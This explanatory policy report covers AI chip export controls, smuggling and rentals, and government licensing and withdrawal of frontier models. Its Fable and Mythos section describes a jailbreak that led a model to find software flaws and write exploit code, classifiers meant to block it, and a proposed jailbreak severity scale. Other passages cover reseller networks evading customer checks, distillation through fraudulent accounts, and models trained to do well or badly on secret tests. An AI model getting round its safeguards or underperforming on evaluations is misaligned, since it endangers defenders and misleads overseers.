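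In an earlier estimate, published in 2025, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The two estimates cover different periods, so they could both be right. Inspectors could narrow the range by visiting a random sample of foreign data centres and checking their chips' serial numbers against Nvidia's sales records.

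Prosecutors have dealt with only a small part of the trade. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. That is about 1.5% of the $11 billion that Nanos and colleagues estimate for 2026. In early 2025, prosecutors in Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that had gone on to Malaysia and may have contained Nvidia chips.

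The most important investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ABC News reported that the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, that Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, and that the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. The report mentioned no charges. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* carried a headline putting the related chip sales to China at more than $7 billion.

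Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, though Nanos and colleagues described him as back in charge by early December. Whatever investigators conclude about Megaspeed, Nvidia has the same conflict of interest that Binance had, because export controls rely on it to examine its customers and it earns more if they pass.

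### The rental market before and after

Customs records don't cover rented chips, because the chips never enter China. Contracts delayed or cancelled after the November rule give a rough idea of the market's size. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of such AI cloud business, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If that were all three-year rentals, it would represent about 160,000 chips at $3 per chip-hour, or about 80,000 at $6. These prices and the contract length are illustrative, and the count leaves out any rentals that continued under the threshold or the 90-day grace period.

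Companies had started to pull back before the rule took effect. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that Nvidia was requiring its cloud partners to do at least 51% of their business with customers from outside China. A week later, Nvidia warned customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits, according to *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026).

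Chip sellers then went further than the law, telling cloud companies that they would supply no chips if any of the capacity would go to Chinese firms, according to a CNBC report cited by Stan (2026) in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*. The rule would let a data centre rent hundreds of H200s to a Chinese customer without a licence and apply for permission to rent more. But a seller gains little from that customer and could lose its business if it misjudges who owns the company. Cloud firms that depend on these sellers are therefore effectively banned from renting to Chinese firms, even where the rule would allow it or they could get a licence.

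BIS's claims about past rentals, which Morrison Foerster calls "contestable", may also have made sellers more cautious. If the agency treats old contracts as violations, a company that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions could be penalised for business it had good reason to think was legal. Clear guidance and a few early licences for harmless customers might make sellers less cautious, but officials who wanted a ban all along have little reason to offer either.

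Thousands of B300s have come up for sale since the rule took effect, many of them originally meant for data centres with Chinese customers. Asian data centres are seeking American tenants instead, and B300 rents have fallen by about 7% in a month. Some of the capacity that Chinese developers lost has therefore gone to their competitors at lower rents. China has threatened countermeasures.

### What the controls cost Chinese developers

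Smuggled chips are expensive. Downing reported that a rack of B300s was selling for $2.8 million on the black market even before the November rule. Higher prices reduce the number of chips a developer can buy with the same budget. They also increase *G*, the smuggler's gain, so enforcement has to become stricter to deter the same number of people.

Losing rented chips could also slow Chinese developers' releases. A hypothetical company that now releases a major model every six months might manage only one a year.

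The resulting delay would be modest. The average age of the company's newest model would rise from three months to six, so the company would fall about three months further behind, provided each new model was as close to the frontier on release as before. With much less compute, new models might be further from the frontier on release, and the gap would then grow with each release.

Three months could matter a great deal when defenders are rushing to prepare for a dangerous ability, as in Toner's adaptation buffer, but would matter much less in a long industrial rivalry. Chinese open-weight models have stayed within months of the best American models despite four years of chip controls, which critics take as proof that the controls failed. Smuggling and legal rentals supplied much of the missing compute during those years, so the record is mostly evidence about leaky controls and cannot settle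 what effective ones would do.

SemiAnalysis expects some Chinese developers to respond by training models in China and running them in data centres abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Training is easier with all the chips close together, but separate clusters can be used to run a model for many customers. If developers split their work this way, the rule will have pushed the training that Washington most wants to observe into a country where it has no inspectors. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on renting partly for this reason.

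Scarcity has also encouraged efficiency. DeepSeek's engineers wrote software to work around the H800's slower connections, and the company published many of its methods. These methods reduce the harm the controls do to Chinese developers, but American companies can use them on far more chips.

### Whether controls build up a rival

Huang has argued for years that the controls help China's chip industry. In May 2025 he called them a failure and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. Every Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia becomes a potential customer for Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier. These customers' orders pay for new factories, and their engineers find faults in Huawei's chips and software. Huawei could eventually sell the improved chips to other countries, where the United States would have no control over them. Lewis's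 examples of Turkish drones and European satellites followed this pattern.

Nvidia profits from sales to China, so the argument deserves close scrutiny, though it could still be right. Supporters of the controls reply that China was trying to replace foreign chips long before 2022 and has sometimes refused American ones. In 2025, for example, its regulators told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Supporters conclude that selling China more chips would not have kept it dependent on American suppliers.

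The second reply is that orders and money cannot quickly replace the chipmaking machines that Chinese factories lack. The Netherlands has not let ASML sell its most advanced equipment to China, so Chinese factories have to use older methods that produce fewer working chips. Bills in the US Senate would press the Netherlands and Japan to restrict more of the equipment they still sell, according to ABC News. If such measures hold, Huawei could for years have more customers than it can supply.

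The disagreement is partly about a leakage rate:

leakage rate = extra Chinese production caused by the controls ÷ foreign compute withheld.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the controls withhold 100 units of compute every year and cause Chinese factories to make 10 extra units in the first year, rising by 15 each year. By the seventh year, the factories make 100 extra units, so the controls no longer reduce China's supply. Over the seven years, China still gets 315 fewer units than it would have without the controls, a leakage rate of 55%. After that, the controls add to China's supply each year, and some of the chips may go abroad.

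Someone who expects the most dangerous AI systems within a few years would accept that bargain, but someone who expects a contest lasting decades might not. The choice also depends on how fast the extra production grows, which is hard to measure because nobody can observe how much China would have invested without the controls. Comparing China's production of AI chips with its production of ordinary chips, which the United States restricts much less, would at least show whether the controlled part has grown unusually fast.

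## Licensing and withdrawing AI models

Officials can count chips, but a finished AI model is a very large file of numbers. A government's power over it depends mainly on who holds copies. In June 2026 an American developer took two of the world's most capable models offline within hours of a government order. An order could not have withdrawn models that people had already downloaded.

### Services and downloads

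A developer that keeps a model on servers it controls can refuse a customer, block a type of request or turn the model off for everyone. It gives up these powers for good once it publishes the weights.

A government that finds a published model dangerous can order websites to remove the file and cloud companies to stop running it, but people who have already downloaded the model still have their copies. They can also retrain it to answer requests that its developer taught it to refuse.

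The largest open-weight models are too big for a laptop, but a single server can run them. A trillion parameters stored at four bits each take up 500 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of eight Nvidia H100 chips. At $3 per chip-hour, a server with eight of these chips rents for $24 an hour. Customer checks that begin at the compute needed for a large training run would not apply to someone renting it.

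A government can license a hosted model and withdraw the licence later, but its only good chance to stop an open-weight model is before release.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards, including *classifiers*, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few vetted organisations for defending their computer systems.

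1. **12 June.** The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.
2. **26 June.** A second letter exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies got Mythos back, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable stayed off.
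3. **30 June.** The department withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Fable returned the next day.

The government was worried about a *jailbreak*, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Officials feared that hostile users could do the same.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open-weight models. Every model the company tested could also reproduce the demonstration. If that is right, everything in Amazon's report was already available abroad, and the order kept nothing from attackers. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, with its most valuable product at stake. Officials may also have feared that a better jailbreak would unlock Mythos's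 abilities. Anthropic thinks somebody will probably find a jailbreak that works broadly.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so the restriction also burdens honest customers, as gambling limits do.

### How a licence requirement became a ban

The order let Americans keep using both models and let foreigners apply for permission, but in practice nobody could use them because Anthropic couldn't tell the two groups apart.

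An internet address shows roughly where a user is, but not their nationality. A Canadian engineer in Texas looks the same to Anthropic as an American at the next desk, and the two may even share a company account. Anthropic may also never learn who uses the products other firms build on its models. With a few weeks' notice, Anthropic might have restored access for some verified Americans, but the order took effect at once. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig now advises companies to consider whether they need controls based on AI users' nationality.

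Mythos returned to service before Fable, although it was the more dangerous model. It had few users and Anthropic already knew who they were, so officials could approve a list of them. Fable had safer settings but a huge number of customers whom nobody had checked. The exemption for partners' foreign employees also suggests that officials cared more about which organisation was using Mythos than about the nationality of individual users.

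Binance had faced a similar choice when American law barred it from serving Americans without registering. It didn't know who its customers were either, and it kept serving Americans. A supplier that can't reliably check who its customers are has to break such a rule or turn everyone away, and its choice depends on how much it fears getting caught.

### The legal dispute

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for a particular export. The department had often sent such letters to companies selling chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of this one unprecedented.

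The letter relied on a power to control emerging technologies and on a rule about foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) raises three doubts about it:

- The department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology.
- Its old opinions that remote access was not an export, which had let Chinese companies rent chips abroad, were still on its website. The pending bill on remote access also suggests that the department lacked power over it.
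- The rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter covered every foreigner in the world.

The law firm accepts that public reports of what the models could do were evidence for the fear behind the order. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The department withdrew it 18 days after issuing it.

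In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, under a law with a transparent and fair process. It complained that the government's letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. It also argued that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would stop all new releases, since no developer can prevent jailbreaks completely.

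Some observers suspected a grudge, because the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. An innocent explanation is that Amazon's report was about Fable and not about a competitor's model. Publishing the letter and the evidence would have let outsiders judge between the two explanations.

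After the dispute, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it in an attack, and how easily others could find it. The first criterion is in effect a test of foreign availability. According to Anthropic, Amazon's technique would score close to zero.

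### Executive Order 14409

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an order that seemed to rule out licensing. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a voluntary process:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of how well models can carry out or assist cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which ones count as "covered frontier models".
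2. A developer can ask whether its model is covered.
3. It can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen important computer systems.

Under the order, none of this authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". An earlier draft reportedly called for up to 90 days of access (Arnold & Porter, *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight*, 2026). The president withdrew that draft in May, reportedly because he feared it would hold American companies back against Chinese ones.

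The test covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon would not qualify on that ground. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that developers could decline to take part, that 30 days might be too short to find the risks, and that the files agencies collect about the models could attract hackers.

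### Voluntary review or licensing

Critics say the US government has built a licensing regime without admitting it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the fullest case. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The government approved a broad launch on 8 July. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) says that Anthropic and OpenAI also began to need government approval for their lists of early users that month, citing a CNBC report based on two unnamed sources.

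The White House says that participation is voluntary, and the order's text supports this. No law required OpenAI to wait. But Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, and giving approval is the role of a licensing authority.

Whether a request is voluntary depends on what happens to a company that refuses. Approval for GPT-5.6 took 12 days, and the order against Fable lasted 18. If only lost days mattered, a developer would wait for approval only if it thought refusing carried more than a two-in-three chance of a similar shutdown. But a shutdown does more damage per day than a delay, because customers already rely on the model. It can also frighten investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. A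 much smaller chance of a shutdown could therefore make a developer comply.

Secrecy adds to the pressure because a developer must approach the government to learn whether its model is covered, as the newsletter hightechir points out in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. The newsletter also considers the opposite possibility, that the framework will become irrelevant if nothing makes companies take part. The administration finished the framework in August but showed it only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

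There is good reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers could otherwise train models to do well or badly on them. That reason doesn't apply to the deadlines, the grounds for refusal or the appeals process. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that hiding the rules favours the large companies that have read them. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could also use secret approvals to reward political allies. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on models, with public disclosure and court review.

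At the end of September, six companies signed a joint commitment with the White House to adopt internal controls and independent audits. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described the commitment as a continuation of self-regulation. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed it as a positive step in many ways. Audits could show whether developers keep their promises, but not when the government will step in.

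The critics are right about the leading closed models. In June and July their developers waited for the government's consent, as they would under a licence, but without the published criteria that a licence normally has. Open-weight models are not licensed at all. Officials told companies in August that the review would exclude these models for now, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese outlet Yicai. The framework therefore covers only the models that a government can still withdraw after release.

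### China's registration and Italy's ban

China has in effect licensed AI services since August 2023. Before offering the public a chatbot or image generator able to influence opinion, a company must assess the product's safety and register it with the internet regulator. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies should prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and the service should give acceptable answers at least 90% of the time. Companies must also verify users' identities, usually through a phone number linked to an identity document. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 services.

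Registration on this scale shows that an authority can process hundreds of AI services without stopping an industry from growing. It is weaker evidence that officials can recognise a dangerous model, because the Chinese tests concentrate on a service's output, including its political content. The rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China and do not control what people elsewhere do with the open weights that Chinese companies publish.

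Italy is the best-studied case of a country losing access to an AI service. At the start of April 2023, its data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy. OpenAI could comply by shutting out users in Italy because the order depended on location, not nationality. Access returned after four weeks, once OpenAI had responded to the authority's concerns, so the ban worked like a licence suspended until its holder meets certain conditions.

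| | What the government required | How the supplier sorted users | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department order | Licence for any foreign national | It could not | Fable off for everyone for 18 days |
| Executive Order 14409 | Nothing by law | With the government, by choosing partners | GPT-5.6 limited to partners for 12 days |
| China's registration | Safety assessment before public launch | Identity checks | 302 registered services by the end of 2024 |
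| Italy's ban | Privacy changes | By location | ChatGPT off for four weeks |

The first research on the Italian ban, Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), attracted attention by reporting that programmers' output fell by about 50% in the first two working days. This figure is the drop in the chance that a programmer would publish a new software release, which is rare on any given day. Broader measures of output showed no clear change.

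*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), a later version of their paper, replaced this result. It compared programmers in Italy with those in Austria, France and Spain, using records of more than 36,000 people on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It found no significant effect on overall output in the first four working days, although Italians resolved fewer reported problems. Less experienced programmers did more, and project owners accepted more of their work. One possible reason is that ChatGPT in 2023 often gave beginners faulty code whose errors they could not spot.

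*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal for four months and found the reverse. Output fell by 6.4% during the ban, and ChatGPT had raised beginners' productivity the most. The longer study is better evidence of how much a lasting ban would reduce output, because a software project can take weeks and the shorter study mainly captures the first disruption.

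Kreitmeir and Raschky also found a jump in Italian searches for virtual private networks and in the use of Tor, an anonymity network. Neither figure measures how many people got back into ChatGPT, so nobody can calculate a leakage rate.

The size of the fall in output roughly indicates how many programmers got round the ban. If a third of the Italian programmers used ChatGPT regularly and all of them lost access, an average fall of 6.4% means that their own output fell by 19%. If half of these users got round the ban, the output of the other half fell by 38%. Bonabi and colleagues cite a field experiment in which another AI tool helped programmers complete about 26% more tasks, and losing a tool that useful would cut output by about 21%. So either few programmers got round the ban or the 6.4% estimate is too high. Many employers also prohibit tools that disguise a user's location, which would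 have limited circumvention at work.

### How far behind open-weight models are

If a licensed developer turns someone away, that person can wait for an open-weight model to catch up. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured that wait by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on a general index of ability.

| Open-weight model | Days behind at release |
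|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December.

Other measures give similar results. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used the length of the tasks that models can complete to estimate a lag of about 4.4 months. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn that every benchmark reflects the period when it was designed, so no single set of benchmarks can compare models fairly over several years. A general index can also hide a longer or shorter lag in the ability that a regulator fears most.

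On Raschka's index, no public closed model matched Kimi K3.1 Pro's score of 337 until Fable 5.1 in September, so Fable 5 must have scored lower. By 4 November, 148 days after Fable 5's release, anyone could therefore download a model that had a higher general score than Fable 5 and that no company could withdraw. The June order would have lost much of its value by November even if Anthropic had never got its models back.

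Washington debated a ban on open weights this summer and decided against it, according to Mozilla. An American ban might have kept Amazon from publishing Ergo. But Kimi, a Chinese model that was about three months ahead of Ergo, would have remained available. For now, a ban on American open weights would mostly lead people to download foreign models instead.

### Resold access and copied models

Someone refused by a developer can also buy access from a reseller. The reseller opens many accounts under false or borrowed identities and passes its customers' requests through them. The developer sees only the reseller's accounts, much as a cryptocurrency exchange sees only one customer when an offshore rival trades through it for its own customers. In February 2026 Anthropic said it had found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

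Resold access to a model is less useful than a downloaded copy, because the developer's classifiers still screen each request and the developer can close the accounts. Resale lets people get around rules about who can be a customer, but the limits on what the model will do still apply.

Competitors can use the same accounts to copy a model through *distillation*, which means collecting its answers and training a weaker model to imitate them. In 2023, Stanford researchers paid less than $500 for 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model and spent under $100 more to train a small model called Alpaca on them. Alpaca imitated the larger model's style well but did not match its full range of knowledge and skill.

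Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate user could reach, so the developer would have to find the accounts by looking for similar requests or shared payment details. Outsiders can't check the totals because Anthropic holds the account records, and it has a commercial interest in restricting these rivals.

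Nobody knows how much of the open models' progress comes from copying closed models. Researchers could compare how long open models take to match abilities that closed developers offer freely with how long they take to match those that closed developers block or reserve for vetted customers. If the lag is much longer for restricted abilities, better customer checks would slow open-weight models too. If the lags are equal, the open developers probably don't rely on copying.

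### What a licence can buy

Copying also affects how much time a licence can gain. Suppose a closed model is ready on day 0, and an open-weight developer will independently match it 90 days later. Under a staged release like the one in Executive Order 14409, the government examines the closed model for 30 days, trusted partners then use it for 30 days to repair their systems, and the public gets it on day 60.

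| | Immediate release | Staged release, rival works alone | Staged release, rival copies the public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners get the closed model | Day 0 | Day 30 | Day 30 |
| Public gets the closed model | Day 0 | Day 60 | Day 60 |
| Open-weight equivalent appears | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 150 |
| Partners' time before public release | None | 30 days | 30 days |
| Partners' time before the open equivalent | 90 days | 60 days | 120 days |

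If the rival works alone, the review gives the partners 30 days to prepare before attackers can try the closed model, but leaves them 30 fewer days to prepare for the open one. If the partners got the model on day 0, while officials were still examining it, they would have 60 days before the public release and all 90 before the open equivalent. The order gives the government access first, which makes sense only if vetted partners might misuse the model or let somebody steal it.

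Anthropic had already tried a staged release, though no law required it. It announced an earlier version of Mythos in April, let selected organisations use it to find and repair flaws, and released Fable to the public about two months later. That period should be judged by how many of the serious flaws those organisations found were repaired before 9 June. If most were still unrepaired, a longer review would help only with more people to make repairs.

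A delay as short as two or three months mainly helps defenders who can make repairs quickly. A regulator could still justify it for a model that makes attacks much easier.

The developer of a hosted model can also record misuse and close accounts after release, and a licence can require this. These duties remain useful after an open-weight equivalent appears, as long as most people still prefer the hosted service. But limits on who may use an ability lose most of their value once that equivalent is available, because determined attackers can download it and the limits restrict only people who obey the rules. A licence could make those limits expire once tests show that an open-weight model has matched the ability, unless the regulator can show that they still prevent harm.
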